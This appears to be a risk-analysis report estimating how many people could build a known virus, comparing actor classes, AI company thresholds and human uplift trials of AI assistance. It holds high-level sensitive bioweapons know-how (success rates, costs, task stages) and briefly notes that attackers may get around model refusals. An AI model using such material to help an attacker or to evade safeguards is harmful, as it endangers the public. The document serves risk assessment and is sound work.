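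Experts disagree about how high the skill barrier is. In 2015 a World Health Organization working group judged that a skilled technician, or undergraduates with experience of viruses, could recreate a dangerous virus with sustained effort, which would mean that many people without doctorates could already succeed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), from which Righetti takes the state spending figures, treats the work as much harder to learn. If she is right, even a PhD in a related field may not be enough.

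The same disagreement affects estimates of how much AI could change. In a 2014 study that Righetti cites, Revill and Jefferson doubted that amateurs were involved in such work, but thought that information technology might make experts' knowledge easier to discover. An AI system that could watch a beginner's experiment and correct mistakes would do some of a mentor's work, but it would not supply a laboratory or a disciplined organisation.

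### Why Righetti sorts by education

Righetti's calculation replaces the two classes of individuals with the three educational groups. PhDs in laboratory biology correspond to the highly skilled individuals, and STEM graduates and everyone else make up the non-experts.

Righetti gives two reasons for using education. Most of the existing literature on biological weapons discusses expertise, and governments publish data on degrees. The split also produces large differences in the estimated chance of success:

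| Group | Could make a known virus if nobody intervened | Would also get past real-world obstacles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 1% | 33% | 0.33% |
| Everyone else | 0.1% | 33% | 0.033% |

On these baseline estimates, a randomly chosen laboratory biology PhD is about 40 times as likely to be capable as a STEM graduate and about 400 times as likely as someone in the last group. The smaller groups contribute fewer capable people in total than these ratios suggest, because Righetti assumes there are over 100 times as many STEM graduates as laboratory biology PhDs.

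A degree is only a rough sign of practical skill. Many biologists work entirely on computers, so Righetti counts only about 30% of American biology doctorates as relevant. People who graduated decades ago may have forgotten techniques or never learned current ones. An experienced technician without a doctorate would be placed in a group below their actual skill level. The STEM group includes biologists, engineers and mathematicians, who would start with very different knowledge.

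Education may matter at later stages too. Righetti used the same escalation probability, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, for all three groups. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people who have been very accurate in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates. The median reviewer in each set thought this probability would differ between the three groups.

Righetti mentions wealth and "agenticness", roughly a person's initiative, as other ways to sort people. The model already takes wealth into account by counting only people who could afford an attempt. Sorting people mainly by wealth would have a serious weakness, because it would rank Aum far above a trained scientist with a modest salary, even though Aum's biological work failed.

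Initiative is harder to dismiss. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", held a doctorate in mathematics and sent bombs over more than 15 years. He would be one of some 20 million STEM graduates if actors were sorted by education, but close to the top if they were sorted by initiative. Righetti observes that someone that persistent could become an expert. A STEM graduate who spent more than two years learning laboratory biology could get a PhD in it, so the boundary between STEM graduates and experts breaks down over long periods.

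Initiative is difficult to count because no government records it, so Righetti estimates how quickly would-be attackers give up. Of those who put in one month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Righetti applies these estimates to all three groups and uses them to judge their laboratory success rates. Most of the non-experts in the model would therefore stop within months, and an AI system that helped only the most persistent would raise the group's success rate very little.

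### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's split

Righetti's classes have the same names as those in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024), a report by Rose, Moulange and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on testing AI models, also uses CLTR's classes. In its descriptions, novices have less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. Highly skilled individuals work alone, with post-doctoral expertise in a specific field and limited access to facilities. Somewhat capable groups have tens of researchers, and moderately capable groups have hundreds.

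CLTR defines its two classes of individuals differently from Righetti. Righetti counts someone with a biology degree as a non-expert, but that person knows too much to be a CLTR novice and too little to be one of its highly skilled individuals. Righetti counts someone who has just finished a PhD as highly skilled, but they may fall short of CLTR's post-doctoral standard.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A test that compared only complete beginners with post-doctoral specialists would leave out this group.

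Righetti reports CLTR's estimates of how likely each class of actor currently is to succeed with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. CLTR gives novices a "remote" chance (0–5%) and somewhat capable groups a "realistic possibility" (40–50%), and it considers highly skilled individuals "likely" to succeed (55–75%).

CLTR's figure for skilled individuals is about three times Righetti's 20% for laboratory biology PhDs. CLTR's narrower definition could explain much of the gap. If one PhD in five were a specialist with a 65% chance and the rest had a 10% chance, the average for all PhDs would be 21%, close to Righetti's figure.

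CLTR rates a group with tens of researchers below one skilled person. Having to coordinate and keep more people quiet could reduce a group's chances, but the rating is still odd, because a group with a highly skilled member could presumably let that person work alone. Modellers should not assume that a higher actor class always has a higher chance of success.

Other sources divide actors differently. Montague (2023), whom Righetti also cites, argued that lone actors and very small organisations lack the resources for such attacks, and considered small ideological organisations the most relevant threat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates "scientifically naive" users from experts and concludes that both can cause biological harm without AI. This is compatible with CLTR's low rating for novices, because biological harm includes attacks far smaller than a pandemic.

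These disagreements affect estimates of where AI would add risk. If skilled individuals already have a 65% chance of success, perfect assistance could raise it by at most 35 percentage points, or about half. If novices have a 1% chance, AI assistance that raised it to 10% would multiply it by ten. Righetti's focus on non-experts follows from this reasoning and would be less justified if Montague's view of skilled individuals were correct.

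The classes that benefit also depend on the kind of help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* took two tasks from CLTR's report. Experts expected AI assistance with either task to benefit skilled individuals and somewhat capable groups. They listed moderately capable groups for only one of the tasks, and novices for only the other.

### Organised crime and the cyber tiers

None of NIST's three non-state profiles for chemical and biological misuse is a criminal business, whereas profit-driven criminals are central to models of cyber misuse. In six of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the attackers target organisations with money or valuable data. NIST likewise begins its advice on cyber actors by distinguishing state-linked hackers from criminals who want money. It then suggests dividing the criminals by sophistication and by goal, such as ransomware or the theft of intellectual property.

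An epidemic offers no way to make money comparable to ransomware, which lets a gang choose its victim, demand payment and repeat the attack the next week. Repeated cybercrime also leaves a record of attacks and payments from which a modeller can estimate how often each kind of actor strikes, whereas the evidence on biological weapons consists of a few unusual cases spread over decades.

Leaving out organised crime removes some capable actors from the model. CSIS considers terrorist groups generally less capable than sophisticated criminal organisations, because terrorist groups often lack technical expertise, discipline and specialised staff. Righetti's definitions describe resources, not motives, so they can include criminal organisations. One that hired 20 relevant PhDs and spent $20 million on a laboratory would count as a somewhat capable group. Modellers would still have to estimate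 separately whether a criminal organisation would ever want to do this.

RAND's cyber levels do not work for biology because an actor's budget and training can point to different levels. Righetti's non-expert individuals have between $10,000, the limit for an OC2 operation, and $1 million, the limit for OC3. Matching by budget would therefore put an untrained person with $500,000 in OC3, alongside a team of ten experienced hackers. The same person would be in OC1 if matched by training, but OC1 covers only a few days of work, well short of the month that Righetti requires of a serious attempt.

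Expertise does not transfer between biology and hacking either. A group with 30 microbiologists may have nobody who can break into a computer network, so a developer that wants to know whether a biological attacker could steal a model's weights has to assess the attacker's hacking ability separately.

Capability also spreads less easily in biology and chemistry than in cyber operations. Attackers could use the exploits that the Shadow Brokers leaked without being able to write them. A published laboratory method doesn't give readers the practice they need to carry it out, so a leak would move fewer people into a higher capability class.

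## Who counts as a novice in company thresholds and human trials

AI companies also sort potential attackers by training and resources when they decide how much protection a model needs. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds usually start with an actor with little training. A company can test whether its model has reached such a threshold by recruiting people with a similar background and measuring how much the model helps them. Anyone who uses the result in a risk model assumes that the participants resemble the actor in the threshold and that this actor resembles the people who might attack.

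### The actors in company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each describe the starting actor differently.

| Company | Actor | Harm | Next step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Non-novel weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A "well-resourced team" that makes novel weapons |
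| OpenAI | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Known biological or chemical threats" | An expert who develops a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | None defined by actor |

A mechanical engineer with a bachelor's degree fits Anthropic's example, but it is unclear whether engineering counts as "relevant" to biology under OpenAI's wording. A history graduate fits neither description. Google's criterion is resources, so it could cover the history graduate, the engineer and a virologist with a PhD and modest savings.

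A threshold is harder to reach when it names a less trained actor, because the model has to supply more of the skill. A company whose threshold referred to history graduates would therefore act later than one whose threshold referred to biology graduates, even if both tested the same model.

The companies also measure AI's help against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, as quoted in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for people with basic backgrounds, but for novel weapons it suggests the best AI models of 2023. If older AI models already help novices, a new model that helps no more than they do could still cross OpenAI's threshold.

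At the upper end, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would replace a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there might be hundreds, and the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Such a team could fit Righetti's "somewhat capable group". The threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 was instead for "moderately resourced state programs". Its current policy mentions users backed by top-tier states only at a later threshold, for AI that automates research.

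Google's two levels differ in the severity of harm, but both cover help to actors with low to medium resources. The lower level, added in April 2026, is for help that could lead to "significant but not severe harm". A model that helped only a wealthy state's weapons programme would reach neither level.

Companies have often acted on these thresholds without showing that a novice could succeed. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations on 30 October 2026 and rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model passed OpenAI's indicative marks for High in three of four evaluations.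 It scored 85% on a test of biological risk knowledge, against a mark of 80%, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The test measures what the model knows but doesn't show whether a novice could extract and use that knowledge.

The wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A Google executive said in July that no model had reached a critical level, according to *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026). When Google later assessed Gemini 4 Argon, it could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi). Google's thresholds also cover cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, so this need not mean that the model helps novices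 with biology.

### How a trial stands in for an actor

A human uplift trial starts with volunteers whose background resembles the threat actor's. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Both groups get the same task and amount of time, but only one can use AI. The difference between their success rates is an estimate of AI's effect for people with that background, on that task, in that time. The difference can be negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" in its main term for such studies.

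Righetti states the threshold in the model's AI scenario as a trial result, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus. No published trial has tested exactly that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial, a randomised laboratory study that is the largest public one of its kind. Righetti is a senior author of the paper.

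In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six of them could use the Internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Half of the participants came from biological sciences, 32% from other STEM fields and 18% from the humanities or other subjects.

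The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial's main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each person was in.

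Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points in the Internet group's favour to about seven in the AI group's. A gain from AI as large as Righetti's ten points therefore looks unlikely for these participants, tasks and models.

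The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the Internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

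Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). Righetti's threshold is an elevenfold increase in STEM graduates' chance of making a virus, from 1% to 11%.

The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI rated its help lower at the end than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

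Novices gain much more on written problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate at biology tasks on a computer. It also lists two earlier laboratory studies. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, had results that favoured AI but was too small to be conclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study, and recommends separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. The fourfold figure measures accuracy on computer tasks, so a modeller can't use it as an estimate of laboratory success.

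The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. The AI company Reflection describes a newer but much weaker test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The company gave a small number of novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. Some used Reflection's model Beam, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a working protocol would need.

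Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but reported that the results were not statistically significant and that one participant was a large outlier. The test had no group without AI, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not directly measure how much either model adds to an ordinary Internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

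### How participants differ from attackers

A trial cannot recruit actual attackers, so modellers have to judge how each difference between volunteers and attackers would shift the result. Suppose AI raises volunteers' success rate from 2% to 4%, and attackers are half as likely to succeed as volunteers, with or without AI. AI would then raise attackers' success rate from 1% to 2%. The rate doubles in both groups, but the gain is two percentage points for volunteers and one for attackers. A modeller reusing a trial result must therefore decide whether to apply the ratio or the percentage-point gain to attackers.

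An attacker who cares deeply about the outcome may work harder than a volunteer, so a trial could understate how often attackers would succeed. But extra effort with AI may add little. Hong and colleagues found no clear link within the AI group between how heavily people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

About 84% of the volunteers attended nearly all of the trial's eight weeks. Righetti expects about two-thirds of would-be attackers who put in a month to stop before three months. If attackers give up sooner than volunteers, the trial overstates what a typical attacker would achieve. It also understates what the most persistent attackers could do, because the few who would continue for a year would have far more than the trial's 156 hours. Modellers can estimate success separately for one month, three months and a year,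 and weight each estimate by the share of attackers who last that long.

**Legal exposure.** The volunteers did lawful work in the open, whereas attackers would have to hide their purpose from suppliers, colleagues and the police. The trial's success rates therefore overstate an attacker's chance of completing an attack. Righetti's operational success rate already accounts for these obstacles, so a trial like this one informs only the laboratory success rate. Lowering the trial's result to account for police attention would count it twice.

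The missing filters push the estimate in the same direction. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, refused 29% of the questions on the biological risk test, while GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights but looser limits, refused 9%. Attackers may find ways around refusals, but doing so takes time and skill that the volunteers did not need. Modellers can therefore treat the trial as an estimate for an unprotected model and include a separate probability of getting past the safeguards.

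Hong and colleagues gave volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which attackers would have to pay for. An article that Zhang cites puts the rent of one laboratory bench at $4,600 a month, so two months would use up most of the $10,000 at the bottom of Righetti's budget range for individuals. The trial therefore overstates how well poor attackers would do. Attackers with several hundred thousand dollars could pay for courses or better equipment, and might do better than the volunteers. Righetti counts only people who can afford an attempt, which excludes the poorest but does not give the richest a higher chance of success.

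The volunteers worked independently. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post. Righetti counts groups of up to five people as lone actors. If each member of a group of five independently had a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 27%. Friends with similar training would probably make similar mistakes, which would lower that figure, but pooling their skills could raise it again. A trial of individuals therefore probably understates what a small team could do in the laboratory. It also cannot show whether AI would help a team more than it would help someone working alone. Testing teams directly would be the best remedy, but it would require more volunteers for each result.

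People who sign up for eight weeks of laboratory work are probably more interested in biology, and more comfortable with practical tasks, than the average graduate. Applying their success rate to all graduates would overstate the number of capable people.

Attackers also select themselves, and less is known about how. Righetti's model assumes that, within each educational group, the ability to succeed is unrelated to the willingness to try. If people drawn to mass violence were half as capable as others with the same degree, the model's estimate of the number of capable attackers would be twice the true figure. If they were unusually determined and organised, the estimate would be too low. A trial of ordinary volunteers cannot show whether the assumption holds, so modellers have to study the records of past attackers or vary the assumption to see how much the estimate changes.

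### What "10% more" means for different groups

A 10% relative increase would take STEM graduates from 1% to 1.1%. That gain is far smaller than the ten percentage points in Righetti's threshold and too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

The choice of group matters as much as the choice of unit. In the scenario where AI takes STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, Righetti assumes that the same AI takes laboratory biology PhDs from 20% to 40% and everyone else from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If a company's threshold were a ten-point gain among STEM graduates, the company would have to act, but the same AI would fall far short of a ten-point threshold for people without a science degree.

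The reverse mistake, reading "10% more novices" as a statement about STEM graduates when the trial recruited people with no science training, is more dangerous because it misses most of the newly capable people. Suppose a town has 1,000 STEM graduates and 10,000 other adults, roughly the proportion in Righetti's model. A ten-point gain among the graduates produces 100 more capable people, while the same gain among the other adults produces 1,000. An AI model that helped the other adults that much would presumably help the graduates even more.

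A mixed group of participants can hide the difference. If half the volunteers study biology and gain ten points, and the other half gain nothing, the average gain is five points, which describes neither half. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect depended on earlier biology experience, but they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people completed the harder tasks.

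Their trial included only about 28 people from outside STEM, or about 14 per group if evenly split. Even if none of the 14 succeeded, the true success rate for people like them could be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. That range is far too wide to test Righetti's estimate that AI would raise their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%.

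## Counting individuals who have the skills and means

To use a success rate from a trial, a modeller has to know how many people it applies to. Righetti starts with everyone who has the education and the money, then removes those who would fail in the laboratory or outside it.

### From yearly graduates to a world population

No public register lists people with laboratory training, so Righetti starts from American statistics and multiplies four numbers:

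Number of actors = US people per yearly cohort × effective number of cohorts × share with enough money × scaling from the US to the world

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US people per yearly cohort | 2,600 (1,000–5,000) | 435,000 (350,000–500,000) | 4 million (3–5 million) |
| Effective cohorts | 16 (8–25) | 25 (20–30) | 40 (30–45) |
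| Share with enough money | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
| Scaling to the world | 3.5 (3–5) | 3.5 (3–5) | 4 (3–6) |
| Exact product | 87,360 | 22.8 million | 192 million |
| Righetti's result | 100,000 (20,000–200,000) | 20 million (5–50 million) | 200 million (50–500 million) |
| Final estimate after cross-checks | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |

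The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals. For the PhDs, 2,600 × 16 gives 41,600 Americans, of whom 24,960 have enough money. Multiplying those 24,960 by 3.5 gives 87,360 people worldwide.

Righetti's table has merged cells, with only two figures for money and two for scaling across the three groups. PhDs and STEM graduates share the same figures, since the appendix uses one wealth distribution for both. The arithmetic is consistent with this, because if STEM graduates shared the figures for everyone else, the result would be 435,000 × 25 × 0.3 × 4, or about 13 million, well short of 20 million.

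**Yearly cohorts.** The PhD figure comes from the US National Science Foundation's data on doctorates. Righetti had to judge which fields teach relevant laboratory skills, and counted 2,600 relevant doctorates out of 10,500 in biology in the 2022 data and 3,600 out of 9,800 in the 2019 data, which use an older list of fields. The STEM figure comes from federal education statistics. For everyone else, Righetti doubled the yearly number of bachelor's degrees in all subjects.

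**Effective cohorts.** People aged 20 to 64 make up 45 yearly cohorts, but older cohorts contain fewer graduates. In the late 1970s, American universities awarded only 35–40% as many of these degrees as they do now. Allowing for this reduces the 45 cohorts to the equivalent of 29 for PhDs and 28 for STEM graduates. Righetti then assumes that PhDs' skills lose between 0.5% and 5% of their relevance each year, which lowers their figure to 16. Without this assumption, the number of PhDs would be about 80% higher. A smaller loss for STEM graduates lowers their figure to 25.

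**Money.** Righetti estimates that an attempt would require about $30,000 of disposable wealth (range $10,000 to $100,000). Data on Americans' net worth suggest that about 60% of them could afford this. Graduates tend to be richer than average, which would raise the share to 70%, while terrorists and recent graduates tend to be younger and poorer, which would lower it to 45%. The appendix combines these adjustments into 53% for the two groups with degrees and 45% for everyone else, but the main table uses 60% and 30%. Using 45% instead of 30% would increase the group without degrees from 192 million to 288 million.

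Once a modeller has narrowed the population towards younger and poorer people, the radicalisation rate applied later should be specific to that group. Righetti notes that this rate may differ from the rate for the whole population.

To scale the American figure to the world, Righetti uses a multiplier much smaller than the population ratio of about 25, because graduates and money are concentrated in rich countries. The high-income countries together have 3.6 times the US population. A comparison of STEM graduates in eleven leading countries gives a multiplier of 11, or 3.6 without China and India.

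A multiplier of 3.5 for STEM graduates therefore leaves out most Chinese and Indian graduates, on the grounds that few could afford an attempt. If they all could, the STEM group would have about 72 million members. That is an extreme assumption, but incomes in both countries are rising, so a multiplier based on both degrees and wealth will become outdated faster than one based on degrees alone.

Righetti raised the PhD estimate from the calculated 100,000 to a final 150,000 after comparing it with private work by a biosecurity consultancy, which used other data such as the number of journal articles published in each country. The comparison is not public, so readers can check the 100,000 but not the increase.

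### How long people keep trying

An attacker who keeps trying for a year is more likely to succeed than one who stops after six weeks. Righetti models persistence by assuming that half of those still trying drop out each time the period doubles. Of everyone who tries for at least one month, about 1/*t* are therefore still trying after *t* months.

| Still trying after | Share | 90% credible interval |
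|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

Righetti's text at one point describes the 32% as a share of people who have already put in 1.5 months, but the table uses one month as its base. Only the one-month base fits the halving rule, under which half of those who reach 1.5 months would also reach three months.

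The historical evidence on how long plotters persist is thin. Among 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. Among 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, the shares were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so the plotters might have continued for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks seldom appear in any record, which makes the average person who starts a plot look more persistent than they are.

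### Laboratory success

The model accounts for persistence through the laboratory success rate, not as a separate factor. Much of the evidence for that rate comes from a survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of success after different amounts of effort. For STEM graduates, the median estimate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve.

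Combining those answers with Righetti's persistence figures gives an average for the whole group. This version of the calculation assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months and that people who persist for more than twelve months do no better than those who stop at twelve.

| Length of effort | Share of people | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
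| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total is very close to the 1% that Righetti adopts for STEM graduates. More than half of it comes from the 8% who persist for a year, so the estimate depends heavily on that share. If the share were 30%, the top of Righetti's interval, this group alone would contribute 2.1%.

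For PhDs, the survey implied about 11%. Righetti chose 20%, which is between this and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's much higher estimate. His interval is 5% to 50%. The interval for STEM graduates is 0.1% to 4%. For everyone else, the detailed calculation uses 0.05%, with an interval of 0.005% to 0.2%, although the summary table lists 0.1%.

Righetti also tried a check based on general research into human error. If the work consists of 100 routine actions and an expert gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance of an error-free run is 0.98 to the power of 100, or 13%. A novice who makes four times as many errors would have a 0.02% chance, so a fourfold difference in the error rate changes the result more than 500-fold. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct a mistake, so it is a weak guide to what a persistent person could do.

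The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Of the participants without AI, 6.6% completed the three core tasks in about two months. Righetti's rule implies that only half of would-be attackers would last that long, which would reduce the figure to about 3%. This is above Righetti's 1% for STEM graduates but inside the interval. The 3% is probably too high for making a virus from start to finish in that time, because the participants had a working laboratory and did the tasks separately. However, it leaves out people who would succeed after more than two months.

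### Operational success among those who succeed in the laboratory

Besides supplier checks and the police, the operational success rate covers the difficulty of setting up a working laboratory at home. Righetti estimates it only for people who would already succeed in the laboratory:

P(both) = P(laboratory success) × P(operational success, given laboratory success)

The condition matters because the same people may be good at both laboratory work and the operational side. Someone who has taught themselves difficult laboratory work is probably more careful and determined than the average graduate. If 20% of all graduates could handle the operational side, the rate should be higher among the few who succeed in the laboratory. If laboratory success were mostly luck, the two rates would be about the same.

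Righetti looked for evidence in records of past crimes:

- In a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 did (21%).
- Studies of lone attackers found that between a fifth and a quarter told someone specific details of their plans, which suggests that at least that many would fail.
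- Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target (6%). Righetti treats this as a lower bound, since few targets have such heavy protection.
- Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded (78%). Righetti treats this as an upper bound because the thieves had more resources than most lone attackers.

The weapons database is the closest match, but it probably records successes more completely than failures. Many of the "successes" also involved substances that are easier to obtain than an epidemic virus.

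From this evidence, Righetti puts the rate at about 20% for untrained people in general and higher for those who have succeeded in the laboratory. The higher figure is 50% in the text but 26% (interval 10–70%) in the table beside it. The table gives 65% (40–100%) for PhDs, because they have more plausible reasons to buy laboratory supplies. The executive summary has a third set of figures, with 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups.

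The summary table also labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". That must be a mistake, since the detailed calculation uses the figure as a success rate to multiply by. If the label were right, PhDs would be twice as likely as novices to fail, which is the opposite of Righetti's reasoning.

### From 220 million people to 89,000

Multiplying Righetti's point estimates gives the following funnel:

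| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 30,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational success rate | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Could succeed at both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |

STEM graduates outnumber PhDs by about 133 to 1 in the starting population. A PhD is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, which reduces the ratio to 6.7 to 1. A PhD who succeeds there is also 2.5 times as likely to get past the operational obstacles, which leaves 2.7 capable STEM graduates for each capable PhD. Righetti's own figures for the last stage give a ratio of about 4.5.

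The bottom row adds up to 97,500 people. Righetti's own figures for the three groups are 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000, which add up to 171,000. The main result of the Monte Carlo simulation is a median of 89,000, with an interval from 23,000 to 405,000. These totals differ mainly because they are different kinds of average.

The true number is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The mean is more sensitive to very large values. If a group is equally likely to contain 10,000, 50,000 or 300,000 capable people, the median is 50,000 but the mean is 120,000.

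Righetti's intervals are lopsided in the same way. The laboratory success rate for STEM graduates is estimated at 1%, and its interval of 0.1% to 4% extends three percentage points above the estimate but less than one point below. Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, in which the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For this interval, the median is 0.63% and the mean is about 1.2%. The point estimate of 1% lies between them, so multiplying point estimates gives neither the median nor the mean of the final number.

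| Method | PhDs | STEM | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the medians of the intervals | 13,000 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 63,000 |
| Multiply the point estimates | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Righetti's figures for each group | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 | 171,000 |
| Median of Righetti's simulated totals | | | | 89,000 |

Righetti does not label the group figures as means, but they appear to be. At the laboratory stage, multiplying the means of lognormal distributions with Righetti's intervals gives about 33,000 PhDs, 259,000 STEM graduates and 130,000 others, compared with the reported 33,000, 250,000 and 130,000. At the operational stage, the reported figures for the two groups without PhDs imply a success rate of about 40%, which is between the 26% in the table and the 50% in the text.

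Adding the medians for the three groups doesn't give the median of the total either. One unusually large group is enough to make the total large, and this is more likely with three groups than with one. The simulated median of 89,000 is therefore higher than the 63,000 in the first row.

The median of 89,000 is a fair estimate of how many capable people there probably are. A modeller calculating expected harm needs the mean, which is nearly twice as high, because expected harm is an average over all possibilities, including those with several hundred thousand capable people. The modeller would also have to keep the three groups separate, because Righetti gives them different radicalisation rates.

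The six subject experts who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 75,000 capable people, with an interval from 20,000 to 238,000. This only modestly supports Righetti's figure, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving their own.

### Other counts of capable people

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published several lower figures. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, started from more than two million people who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or related engineering over 30 years. Esvelt assumed that one in 20 had relevant laboratory training, and that one in 20 of those had enough skill and practice to make most known viruses:

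2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

Esvelt added that there might be a similar number of capable technicians and students, for a total of about 10,000. The two fractions are deliberately cautious assumptions, not measurements. According to Righetti, Esvelt suggested in 2022 that more than one in ten had the training, which alone would double the 5,000.

Esvelt's intermediate figure of 100,000 people with relevant training matches Righetti's figure for PhDs before the private cross-check. The two counts diverge at the last step, where Esvelt keeps 5% and Righetti keeps 20%. Esvelt counts only people whose skills are already well practised, while Righetti includes people who could acquire the skills through months of effort.

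*How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Asterisk's interview with Esvelt, gives a higher figure of 30,000 or more people able to make an influenza virus. Righetti cites numbers from Esvelt's 2022 testimony that give the same total: at least 500 suitably skilled doctoral graduates a year in the United States, counted over 20 years, and a world total three times the American one.

500 × 20 × 3 = 30,000

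Righetti's estimate for PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory is also 30,000. The yearly figures are close too, since 20% of Righetti's 2,600 American doctorates is 520. But the two estimates are not independent, because Righetti consulted Esvelt and used Esvelt's ratio between American and world doctorates as one source for the scaling step.

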